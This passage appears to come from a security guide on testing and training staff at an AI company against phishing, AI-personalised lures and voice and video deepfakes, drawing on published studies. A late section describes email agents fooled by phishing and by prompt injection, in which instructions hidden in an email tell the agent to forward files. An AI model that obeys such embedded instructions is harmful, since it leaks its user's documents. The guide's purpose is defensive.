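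The pretext should resemble something staff receive, ideally an attack a colleague has reported. Two people who know the engineers' work then separately grade its difficulty and discuss any disagreement.

A computer should choose at random who gets which message and when. Tóth and colleagues divided staff into 30 random groups, partly to make people in the same department less likely to warn each other. They sent messages only during working hours, never sent anyone the same message twice, and held the first round before any training.

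Before each test, the company must tell the heads of the security team and help desk, whoever runs the email filters, a lawyer, any staff representatives, and anyone whose name is used in the message. Otherwise the security team may spend a night investigating a harmless email, or a filter may block it and make engineers who never saw it look careful. Everyone else should know that the company runs tests, but not when.

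The fake page should record that someone typed a password and discard the password. Within a few days, the company should tell all staff what the message was, how many people it fooled, and what will change as a result, without naming anyone. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) studied a test at a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees. Nine of the 21 employees interviewed wanted to hear more about the results.

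### Grading a message

The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for rating how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. The rating combines the number of cues that the email is phishing with how well its story fits the recipients' work.

This invented message goes to Sam's team:

> **From:** Compute Scheduling
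>
> **Subject:** Tomorrow's reservation
>
> Hello,
>
> Your team hasn't confirmed its machines on the training cluster for tomorrow. Please sign in and confirm by 17:00, or we will release them to another team.
>
> [Confirm reservation]
>
> Compute Scheduling

Cues are features that might either give the email away or push someone to click. The scale lists 23 kinds, and the grader counts every instance. Sam's message has 11:

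- The sender's display name hides an outside address.
- The address differs from the company's by one letter.
- The button hides where the link goes.
- The company's usual branding is missing.
- The message asks for a login.
- It sets a deadline.
- It threatens the loss of the machines.
- The greeting has no name.
- The signature has no contact details.
- The message imitates a work process.
- The sender poses as colleagues.

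The grader then scores five aspects of the story from 0 to 8, using even numbers only. The grader adds the first four and subtracts the fifth, because training should make the email easier to spot. The scores depend on who receives it:

| Aspect | Infrastructure engineers | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a real workplace process | 8 | 2 |
| Is relevant to the recipients' work | 8 | 0 |
| Fits current events, such as a shortage of machines | 6 | 2 |
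| Makes recipients worry about not clicking | 4 | 0 |
| Recipients have had relevant training or warnings (subtract) | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **22** | **0** |

A total of 10 or less is a weak fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The difficulty follows from both results:

| Cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
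| 9–14 | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| 15 or more | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

The message is therefore very difficult for the engineers to spot but fairly easy for the recruiters. If more engineers fall for it, this doesn't mean they are more careless.

The scoring involves some judgement, so another grader might find only eight cues, though this wouldn't change the engineers' result. Imitating a work process also counts twice, once as a cue that makes the email easier to detect and again as a fit that makes it harder.

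The scale roughly predicts behaviour. Rozema and Davis used it to grade 19 simulated emails, and staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy ones, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. It separates hard emails from the rest better than it separates easy from medium. It can't grade two months of friendly contact with someone like Tomas, and an AI-written email may contain few of the errors it counts.

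### When the click rate falls by itself

A company shouldn't judge its staff by a fixed target for the click rate, because simply sending messages that are easier to spot can lower it. A target of zero is especially unrealistic. ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* quotes the British centre's view that staff who considered every email in depth wouldn't have enough time left to work.

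Some simulated messages are harder to spot than others, so the company can prepare two. Half the staff get message A in spring and message B in autumn, and the other half get them in the opposite order. The share of staff fooled each season then reflects both messages equally. That share could fall for reasons other than training, such as news of a real attack, so the company still needs an untrained group for comparison.

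Employees also warn each other. Four of the 21 people whom Schöps and colleagues interviewed had heard about the test unofficially from coworkers. A company wants such warnings in a real attack, so it shouldn't discourage them. But once a warning has spread through an office, a low click rate there no longer shows how many people would have recognised the message on their own. The company can look separately at clicks from the first hour, or send different messages to people who sit near each other.

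Email filters, antivirus programs and browser extensions may open links to check them, and the testing system can count this as a click. If the IT department changes its filter, the click rate may drop suddenly even if staff behave no differently. To detect these clicks, the company can also send each message to a few unused mailboxes, where any click must come from software.

### How many people a comparison needs

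Suppose 12% of untrained staff would click on a message, compared with 10% of trained staff. Before trying to detect this difference, a company has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong.

Researchers commonly choose 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that if training made no difference, there would be a 5% chance of finding one anyway. The second means that if the difference is real, there is an 80% chance of detecting it. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

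(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The middle part represents the chance variation in the two groups. The company divides by the square of the difference, so small differences require far more people:

| Click rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 10% | 3,800 |
| 12% and 8% | 880 |
| 12% and 6% | 350 |

A higher starting click rate or a stricter standard of proof would raise all these numbers. A start-up with 300 employees could put 150 in each group, but it could then reliably detect a fall from 12% only if the rate dropped to about 3.5% or lower.

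Sending each person several messages helps, but only somewhat, because people who click once are more likely to click again. With six messages each, and repeat clicking about as common as in the university records described below, roughly 1,000 people per group could be enough to distinguish a 12% click rate from a 10% one. A company with 2,000 employees would have just enough people for this if it kept half of them untrained throughout.

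Smaller companies should ask questions that don't depend on percentages, such as whether a caller can persuade the help desk to reset a password. If even one call succeeds, the company has found a weakness.

### What repeat clicks reveal

At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. A manager might conclude that the lesson shown after a click had made people more likely to click again, or that clicking was becoming a habit.

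Neither conclusion follows, because only people who clicked saw a lesson. The "trained" group is therefore made up of people who had just shown that they click. Blaming the lesson for their results is as misleading as blaming a hospital because its recent patients are sicker than everyone else.

The records cover 192,840 messages to 19,341 employees, in 17 rounds between June 2016 and February 2020. One of the researchers' two corrections deals with people's changing records. Someone who has clicked several times is more likely to click now and next time. The researchers gave more weight to surprising events, such as a click by someone who had always been careful, and less to predictable ones. After this reweighting, a person's earlier clicks and reports should no longer predict whether they get a lesson.

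The other correction accounts for lasting differences between people, such as poor technical knowledge or a job with constant time pressure. The university had no direct measure of these, so the researchers estimated them from each person's department, job status, number of emails and response to their first email, and from the kinds of emails and lessons they had received.

| Correction | How much a click raised the chance of clicking next time |
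|---|---|
| None | 11.6 percentage points |
| Changing records only | 9.8 |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 |
| Both | 7.1 |

Hydari and colleagues compare 1.4 with the two highest figures and estimate that stable differences between people may explain roughly 85–90% of the apparent tendency to click again. This share depends on using the lowest estimate. With both corrections, only about 40% of the original gap disappears. They think the true effect of a click probably lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points, so the 85–90% is better read as an upper limit.

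Every click led to a lesson, so we can't use the records to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click. Even an effect of 7.1 points therefore wouldn't prove that the lessons did harm.

If lasting differences between employees largely explain why some click repeatedly, a list of those employees mainly shows who needs better protection. A recruiter who opens strangers' CVs all day may benefit more from a safe way to view files than from more training.

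Some lesson pages seemed to work better than others. When the page had none of the features the researchers examined, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 points. The increase was only 1.3 points if the page used emotional language or a simple rule of thumb. If it also explained how to report a suspicious message, the increase was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Notes on the fake login page also helped, but notes on the email itself slightly increased repeat clicking.

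The university didn't assign these pages at random. The pages first included reporting instructions in June 2018 and emotional language or rules of thumb that November, so staff may have improved for other reasons. Still, a short page with one simple rule and a way to report takes almost no effort to try.

People who clicked on one simulated phishing email were most likely to click on the next when it used the same persuasion tactics. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 11.1 percentage points if the tactics were identical, and by 4.1 points if the emails had none in common. A company should therefore vary the tactics it uses, but a drop in repeat clicking right after a change of tactics doesn't prove that staff have learned.

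### Recruiters, calls and approaches in person

An attacker may make several harmless requests before a harmful one. In a 2017 experiment by Arun Vishwanath, which Hydari and colleagues summarise, a fake Facebook profile sent friend requests to 127 students and asked them for information two weeks later. Students who had accepted the first request were much more likely to comply with the second. A company can simulate this kind of approach, but doing so requires more consent than sending a simulated email.

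To simulate a fake recruiter's attack, the company could ask engineers to volunteer and give each one a practice account. A tester chats with them for a few days, then sends a harmless coding project that records whether they opened it on a disposable machine. Because volunteers know a test is coming, the exercise shows whether they can follow the procedure, not whether they would remember it during a real job search.

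In a phone test, a tester could pose as Sam, an employee who has agreed to this beforehand. The tester calls the help desk, says he has lost his phone, and asks for a login reset. The help desk passes if it calls Sam back on the number in the staff directory. If it agrees to the reset instead, the tester ends the exercise before anyone changes the account.

In-person tests suit staff who are about to attend a conference. Each volunteer learns an invented secret, such as a false number of chips, and knows that a tester may approach during the event. The tester tries to draw out the secret, never asks about real work, and changes the subject if the volunteer starts to reveal real information. The tester explains who they are the same day so that volunteers aren't left wondering what they gave away.

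These exercises may involve only ten or twenty people. The company should use them to find faulty procedures and give staff practice, and shouldn't rank staff by their results.

### Lures to rule out

Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, sent staff a simulated phishing email promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000, after years of layoffs and pay cuts. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, by Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, describes the public outrage and damage to trust that followed.

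An AI company's simulated attacks should not use fake bonuses, pay rises or redundancies. They should also avoid romantic lures and invented family emergencies, which Rozema and Davis excluded from their trial because such messages might cause distress. The company should never send tests to employees' private accounts, even though attackers target those accounts. Employees haven't given their employer permission to deceive them there, and a test could expose a job search or other private matters.

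Staff can learn to recognise a fake bonus email from an example in a course, without anyone spending an hour believing they can pay off a debt. Simulations can therefore follow these rules even though real attackers don't.

### Trust and punishment

Ordinary simulated phishing seems to do less harm to trust than its critics feared. Schiller, Adamsky and colleagues (2024) surveyed 757 employees of a multinational company for *Employees’ Attitudes towards Phishing Simulations*. They found that 86.9% viewed the tests positively or very positively, and found no evidence that staff felt attacked. But the tests gave some employees a false sense of security, and poor communication could make attitudes towards the tests more negative.

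Schöps and colleagues asked employees how stressed they felt immediately after a test, on a scale from 1 to 10. People who had clicked averaged 5.4, while those who had reported the message averaged 3.4. This gap overstates the effect of clicking, because the people who clicked rated an average working day at 5.5. They reported feeling slightly more stressed than before the click, and one wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company". Only 408 of the 7,554 people who had clicked or reported completed the survey, so it may have missed many of the angriest employees.

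How acceptable people find a test depends on its design and on what happens to employees who click. Schwab and colleagues asked 793 UK residents to rate the acceptability of an imagined test from 1 to 10. Asking for employees' consent beforehand raised the rating by 0.9 points, and using a fake pay rise as the lure lowered it by 0.5. Interviewing employees who clicked lowered it by 1.6, and dismissing them lowered it by 3.4, while giving them training made no significant difference.

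Lain and colleagues also mention that staff might fail on purpose to boycott tests they dislike. This seems uncommon. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, respondents rated their likelihood of knowingly clicking at 2.1 out of 10 on average, and only 11 of them gave protest as a reason.

Many organisations punish security mistakes. According to CREST's *Phishing your staff*, 63% of those surveyed inform the employee's manager, 42% use disciplinary measures and 15% name and shame people. Some evidence supports punishment. In a field experiment described in *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2020) found that punishment effectively stopped people from falling for phishing again.

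But gentler methods can work too. In a laboratory experiment, CREST compared a loss of pay, a compulsory course and a brief message. All three made people less likely to fall for phishing. The loss of pay and the course also increased anxiety and mental workload and seemed unfair to people, and the course made them worse at their main task. The brief message had none of these drawbacks.

Critics also argue that people who fear punishment will hide real mistakes. NCSC's *Phishing attacks* similarly warns that a company encourages staff to keep quiet if it seems to value having no reported problems. This is plausible, though CREST notes that researchers had not directly tested some of the claims about blame and reporting. An AI company should still take the risk seriously, because a few hours' silence about a stolen password could do far more harm than dozens of clicks on harmless test emails.

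Punishment would also be hard to apply fairly. Kim and colleagues found that people in higher positions were more likely to fall for phishing, so a company would have to punish its executives more often than its junior staff. It would do better to talk privately with anyone who keeps failing, find out which parts of their job make failure likely, and remove any access they don't need. Discipline should be for people who knowingly break a rule, such as an engineer who lends a colleague his login.

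## Updating the programme for AI-generated lures

In most training trials, hundreds or thousands of employees got the same email. An attacker with an AI system can send each employee a different email tailored to their job. Tailoring emails used to take so long that it made sense only for valuable targets.

### What AI does for the attacker

AI can help with every step of an approach like the one Tomas made to Priya. It can collect public details about her, suggest a story that suits her, write it in fluent English and answer her replies. It can also imitate a colleague's voice and face from recordings and pictures.

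Attackers already use AI for some of this. The network that offered $2,000 interviews used ChatGPT to translate its messages. Researchers have gone further and automated entire phone calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes ViKing, an experimental system that calls people and conducts the whole conversation. It often obtained sensitive information in controlled tests.

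Much familiar advice on spotting phishing no longer works well. Staff can't rely on bad grammar as a warning sign. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five AI models write about 18,000 phishing emails. Other AI models judged the language natural in practically all of them, compared with 51% of a sample of real phishing emails. Correct names and project details are weak evidence that an email is genuine, because AI can find both. Colleagues' warnings also help less, because the email that fooled one employee may look nothing like the one another receives.

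AI-generated lures still show some signs of an attack. Unless the attacker has stolen an account, he has to write from an address that isn't the supposed sender's, and sooner or later he has to ask for something.

### How much personalisation adds

The largest field test, which BIFOLD summarised, covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only email addresses and found public information about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these, AI models read the top search results, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed an email, often a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. A phishing expert wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing per email. The remaining employees got one of two generic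 emails.

About 10% of people clicked on the AI-personalised emails, compared with 4% for the generic ones and 24% for the hand-written ones. AI personalisation seemed to nearly triple the click rate of generic emails, for less than three US cents a message.

This comparison isn't quite fair. Most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and they generally clicked less than other people who got the same email:

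| Public information about the person | AI-personalised | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The last three rows average about 10.4% for personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones, so personalisation came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it. These averages are approximate because each generic figure in those rows comes from only about 100 people. If an attacker wrote to nine such people, the chance of at least one click would be about 42% with generic emails, 63% with personalised ones and 92% at the expert's rate, under the same simplifications as before.

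An attacker could probably do better now. The researchers used small open models released between September 2024 and January 2025, and the university had warned staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. A better model could well beat an expert who has only seven minutes, although Czybik and colleagues treat the expert's result as an upper bound for better models. With 99 emails delivered, the expert's own rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

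A smaller experiment found that AI already matched human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people around universities and divided them at random into four groups:

| Message | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
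| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, generated the AI messages for about four cents each. The click rates are high partly because the volunteers had stated their field of work and were expecting targeted marketing emails.

The AI's tie with the experts is weak evidence that the two are equally effective. Each group had only about 25 people, and the experts wrote one message for many kinds of researcher while the AI wrote to each person individually. A formatting mistake also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert messages. Of the people who got those 11, 72% clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13.

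The time AI saves attackers may matter more than the exact click rates. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand. At that speed, writing to every employee of a 2,000-person AI company would take more than 1,100 hours, while AI could do it for about $80.

A state that wants Priya's training method could always spend 34 minutes on a message to her, so this changes little for her. It matters more for the office manager, the contractor and the new recruiter, to whom an attacker would previously have sent only generic messages. They now need the same lesson as Priya, that a message with accurate details about them can still be fraudulent.

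### When added detail backfires

Details help the attacker only if they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each worker phishing emails at four levels of detail. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most detailed also used the worker's name, job title and duties, a colleague's name and a shared project.

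Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest. The two middle levels did not clearly differ from the lowest.

In a third of their comments about personal details, participants said the details made the message less convincing. One email asked a participant to bring lesson plans, which weren't part of their job. Another was supposedly from an events team, but the workplace didn't have one. Participants were also suspicious when a request came through the wrong channel, such as when an email linked to a document that colleagues would normally share in Microsoft Teams.

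In the German trial, the people with the most public information about them clicked least on the personalised emails. When the models had long profiles, they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete facts, which may have made the emails vaguer. But these people also clicked slightly less on generic emails, so they may be more careful in general. A newer model may use the same material better, so this result shouldn't reassure researchers with long publication lists.

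Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues built their emails from 200 public Instagram accounts and found that 10 to 15 posts gave the models enough material. The models typically used only one or two real details per email and invented the other names and places. Rather than send the emails, the researchers asked 70 people recruited online to rate either AI-written or real phishing emails, along with some genuine business emails. On a five-point suspicion scale, the AI-written phishing scored 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. People who saw the AI-written phishing rated it slightly less suspicious than the genuine emails, which scored 3.11.

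However, the raters weren't the owners of the Instagram accounts, so they couldn't notice false details that would have alerted the real targets. The genuine emails may also look odd to a modern reader because they came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

These four studies measured different things:

| Study | Participants | Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
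| Czybik and colleagues | University staff, warned beforehand | Clicks | Generic phishing | About 4% → 10% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers expecting marketing emails | Clicks | Adapted spam | 12% → 54% |
| Francia and colleagues | Workers who knew the emails were phishing | Stated intention to click | AI emails with less detail | 32% → 43% |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Online raters who weren't the targets | Suspicion, from 1 to 5 | Real phishing | 4.44 → 2.75 |

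In the first three rows, AI appears to multiply success by about 2.5, 4.5 and 1.3, but each figure describes a different comparison, so averaging these results would be meaningless. A company can reasonably plan for personalised emails to fool noticeably more staff than generic ones, perhaps twice as many, but it shouldn't tell its board that 54% of staff will click.

### Cloned voices and faces

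In one type of fraud, a caller with a fake version of the chief executive's voice tells someone in accounts about a confidential deal and says that the company's lawyer will be in touch. Soon afterwards, a call in a second fake voice, supposedly the lawyer's, provides the bank details. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that US prosecutors allege three people took about $129 million from companies in this way between 2024 and 2026. One alleged victim, a British technology company, reportedly lost about $11.5 million. No court has convicted the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny them.

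Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) also lists hospitals and banks among the alleged victims. Its higher figure is presumably in Australian dollars.

Heaton argues that the fakes didn't have to be perfect, because the companies accepted a convincing voice as authorisation for a payment. The second voice also made the first seem genuine, so the victim felt less need to check.

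In the best-known video case, a finance employee at Arup, a large engineering firm, transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other executives. A security manager quoted in *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026) said the employee was the only real person on the call. Hong Kong police said at the time that the employee had suspected phishing when the first message mentioned a secret transaction, but was then reassured by the call, which the attackers had set up.

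Senior staff can be fooled too. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the private bank Fideuram lost nearly €100 million after its chairman mistakenly believed he was talking to a lawyer.

All three cases involved money, not AI secrets. But a caller who can get a payment approved could also ask for a design document or a new login.

People are poor at telling real voices from fake ones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether short recordings were real or fake. About half were fake. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial voice services were the hardest to detect, and players recognised 61.3% of them.

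Almost every call at work is genuine, so doubting real voices would cause constant trouble. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake. An employee who judged calls as the players did would distrust about 359 genuine callers and still have a 29% chance of believing the fake one. Employees would probably be less suspicious at work than players are in a game about fakes, so they would doubt fewer real callers but miss more fakes.

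Bhatti and colleagues played 16 scam-call recordings to 22 people, who correctly told human voices from AI ones only 37.5% of the time and often felt confident in their answers. Participants listened for pauses and filler words such as "um", but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the human and AI voices. The sample is too small to show that people do worse than guessing, but the study suggests that staff shouldn't trust a caller just because hesitations make the voice sound human.

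People also miss many fake videos. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 people judged recorded videos and were more accurate on real ones than on deepfakes.

These studies used recordings, and the two voice studies didn't test clones of people the listeners knew. Sam might notice that a clone of his manager sounds wrong, or he might trust a good clone more because he knows the voice.

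Some trainers suggest asking the person on a video call to turn their head or wave a hand in front of their face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes a test of such challenges against two live face-swapping programs, which needed only one computer with a consumer graphics card. The test involved six volunteers, too few to establish which gesture staff should rely on, and any gesture that works today may stop working when the programs are updated.

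### What to teach instead

**Staff should judge the request, not how well someone presents it.** Priya should ask what would happen if the message were false. If the sender wants a login, money, confidential information or new access, or wants her to install software, she should check the request however natural the message sounds. A demand for secrecy is another reason to check.

People already judge messages partly by the requested action and the channel. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, about three-quarters of comments about the requested action gave it as a reason for suspicion, and nearly all comments about the channel did the same. Better writing doesn't remove these signs, although an attacker who has watched how a company works can make a request look more routine.

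This habit won't expose a friendly first message that asks for almost nothing, such as Tomas's first email or an approach like TA419's. Priya can answer such messages if she keeps to her list of open topics. When the request comes, she needs to check, even if that is two months later and she now likes the sender.

**Staff should confirm sensitive requests through a channel they already know.** Suppose Sam gets a video call from someone who looks like the head of infrastructure and wants access for a contractor. Sam says he will call back, hangs up, and dials the number in the staff directory. He shouldn't use a number the caller gives him or join another call that the caller arranges. If the request arrived by company chat, he should telephone instead of replying there, since an attacker with a stolen login could be reading the chat.

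If nobody answers, the request waits. Executives have to accept this publicly, because staff will skip the next call-back if one gets an angry reaction. None of these experiments tested how many attacks a call-back would stop. The case for call-backs is that they work even if Sam can't tell a real face from a fake one.

**The company should decide in advance which requests need a second person.** The list might look like this:

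| Request | How the first person checks | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a new account or change a supplier's bank details | Calls the supplier on the number already on file | A second finance employee |
| Reset a login after a lost phone | Calls the employee on the directory number, or meets them if that phone is lost | The employee's manager |
| Send a confidential design document outside its project | Speaks to the person asking | The document's owner |
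| Give someone access to training code | Confirms the need with the person's team | The owner of the code |
| Copy or move model weights | Checks the planned work | A second authorised employee |

The company, not the caller, must choose the second person who approves a request. In the alleged $129 million fraud, the caller supplied his own "lawyer", and at Arup the attackers faked a whole meeting. The second person also has to check the request separately, because approving it on a colleague's word adds no protection. The list of requests that need a second approver should stay short, because someone who approves 40 a day will soon stop reading them.

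The course shouldn't spend long on spotting fakes. In the listening game, people in their first five rounds were right 67% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had played more than 15. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds, even though players learned the answer each time. One short demonstration, using the cloned voice of an executive who has agreed to it, should be enough to show why staff need the call-back. The rest of the time is better spent practising the call, including what to say to an impatient boss.

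### Filters and personalised practice

Companies can also use AI to detect lures. Heiding and colleagues gave 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which flagged about 97% of the phishing emails and none of the genuine ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment with volunteers. The commercial filter at the German university caught one of 3,949 emails. A company therefore has to test the particular filter it plans to buy.

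Eighteen genuine emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine emails would have about a 5% chance of letting all 18 through. At a company that receives 100,000 emails a day, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag roughly 1,000 genuine emails daily.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The company could start by having the filter add a warning banner instead of deleting emails, since banners reduced clicks considerably in the Swiss researchers' 2022 trial. But a filter can't reliably distinguish a spy's conference invitation from a real one, because the text may be identical. It also can't check LinkedIn messages or calls to a private phone.

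AI could make practice more relevant too. Heiding and colleagues propose profiling each employee to show which attacks they are likely to fall for, while Francia and colleagues suggest matching examples to people's jobs. Neither team tested whether this makes staff safer.

Matching lures to people's jobs seems the better place to start. Recruiters could practise on false applications and engineers on false requests for computing time, and the company wouldn't need to collect anything about their private lives. A file of every employee's psychological weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. The exposure review can already show people what strangers can find out about them. A person should read every practice email before it goes out. Czybik and colleagues removed four of theirs as inappropriate.

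### When an employee's AI agent reads the lure

Some employees now let an AI agent read their email, draft replies or act on requests. If the agent follows a malicious link or sends a document, the employee may never see the lure, so training can't help them. An agent that only summarises email can also hide warning signs. For example, the summary "Tomas has confirmed the workshop and needs you to sign in" leaves out the strange web address that might have warned Priya.

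*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents. Each had to decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, under ten different system prompts, the hidden instructions that tell an agent how to behave. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when it stressed efficiency. A company that tells its agents to be quick and helpful may therefore lose the protection it expected from its choice of model.

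More detailed instructions can backfire. When Litvak told agents to compare the sender's web domain with the one in the link, they caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both, and against such emails the agents' detection rate fell by as much as half. Some models that had done well with general advice also did worse when given the narrow rule.

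Those tests used emails meant to fool people. An attacker can also hide instructions for the agent inside an email or document, a trick called prompt injection. The employee may see an ordinary invitation while the agent reads an instruction to forward files.

An agent that reads outsiders' messages shouldn't be able to send company documents, enter passwords, install software or grant access by itself. It can prepare such an action, but a person should approve it after seeing the full address, the exact file and the original message. Rules that require a second person's approval should apply to agents too, and an employee's agent shouldn't count as the second person for that employee's own requests.

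The company should write the standing instructions itself and retest them whenever it changes the model or the wording. It should also tell staff not to connect private agents to work accounts. Many will want to because agents save time, so staff are more likely to comply if the company offers an approved agent that is nearly as convenient.

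## Getting suspicious contacts reported

When an engineer calls back a supposed head of infrastructure and discovers that the request was fake, that stops one attempt, but the attacker can still try other engineers. If the engineer reports the attempt, the security team can warn the others and delete the attacker's messages from their mailboxes. The team may also discover that two suspicious contacts came from the same person.

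### One report from start to finish

Suppose nine engineers get an email inviting them to review papers for a workshop, with a link to a fake login page. The times below are invented, but a company with an analyst on duty could aim for them:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The nine emails arrive |
| 09:14 | Sam has never heard of the workshop and presses the report button in his email program. An automatic reply thanks him and tells him not to open the link |
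| 09:22 | The analyst opens the link on an isolated machine and finds a copy of the company's login page |
| 09:30 | She searches every mailbox for the sender, the link and similar wording, and finds eight more emails |
| 09:34 | She removes all nine and blocks the fake page |
| 09:40 | Network records show that two engineers opened the page. She phones both. One typed his password, so she signs him out everywhere and makes him choose a new one |
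| 09:50 | She warns the nine engineers and their teams |
| 11:00 | She tells Sam that he was right and that his report exposed a stolen password |

If an AI system wrote nine different emails, a search for similar wording may find nothing. The analyst must then rely on the link or the sender's domain, and if those differ too, she may find only Sam's copy. Her warning should therefore both describe the request (to sign in for a workshop) and show the email.

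Reports of conversations take longer to become useful. Suppose Priya had phoned the security team on the evening of her dinner with Tomas, a week before he sent his link. The next morning, an investigator asks what he wanted to know and what she told him. The team looks through older reports and finds that a colleague in another office has also been reviewing papers for Tomas. Neither contact seemed very suspicious by itself. Both employees know within two days that a request for a login may follow, which leaves five days before Tomas sends the link.

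### How fast staff can raise the alarm

The Swiss company in the 2022 trial by Lain and colleagues got no benefit from showing lessons to people who clicked on simulated phishing emails, but its report button worked well. About 21,000 employees had the button, and they kept using it for 15 months with no sign of tiring. On average, about 10% of the reports of these emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30–40% within half an hour.

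The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The five-minute estimate is a little optimistic if only eight people report. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of at least one doing so is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight. Even with eight, though, at least one would almost certainly arrive within half an hour.

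In the last five months of the trial, staff also used the button to report 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails, that the reports would have exposed soon after the campaigns began.

The company can expect few of these warnings from victims. Only 6% of the people who did something dangerous with a simulated phishing email, such as entering a password, reported it immediately. The company therefore relies on reports from employees who weren't fooled and could easily have deleted the message.

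People whose jobs involved frequent computer use reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while those whose jobs involved only specialised software reported 7.6%. Most staff at an AI company would presumably resemble the first group, but the trial's reporting results, like its click rates, may not apply to software engineers.

### Why a message to nine people can escape

At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported only 5.62% of simulated emails, less than half the share they clicked on. One reason may be that recipients opened only about 35% of the emails in the campaigns that tracked opens.

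These records end in February 2020, so the rate may be out of date. By 2022, companies that sell reporting tools were saying users were getting better at reporting, but they have an interest in saying so.

At the university's rate, each recipient has a 94.38% chance of not reporting. For the nine engineers, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.9438⁹ ≈ 41%

A report that arrives the next day may be too late. The last two columns of this table borrow the Swiss timings, assuming that 35% of reports arrive within half an hour and 10% within five minutes:

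| Recipients | Any report | A report within 30 minutes | A report within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41% | 16% | 5% |
| 50 | 94% | 63% | 25% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 82% |

A criminal who writes to 300 employees will almost certainly be reported, but one who writes to only nine probably won't be. At ordinary click rates, the chance that at least one of those nine will click is about 70%, so the attacker is more likely to get a click than the company is to get a report. If Tomas writes only to Priya, she is the only person who can report him.

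Like the earlier calculation for clicks, this one assumes that the nine people decide independently and are equally likely to act. If half of all phishing emails are clumsy and get reported 10% of the time, and half are convincing and get reported 1.24% of the time, the average reporting rate is still 5.62%, but the chance that at least one of the nine people reports the email falls to 36%. For convincing emails alone, the chance is 11%, and someone who has researched nine AI experts will probably write a convincing email.

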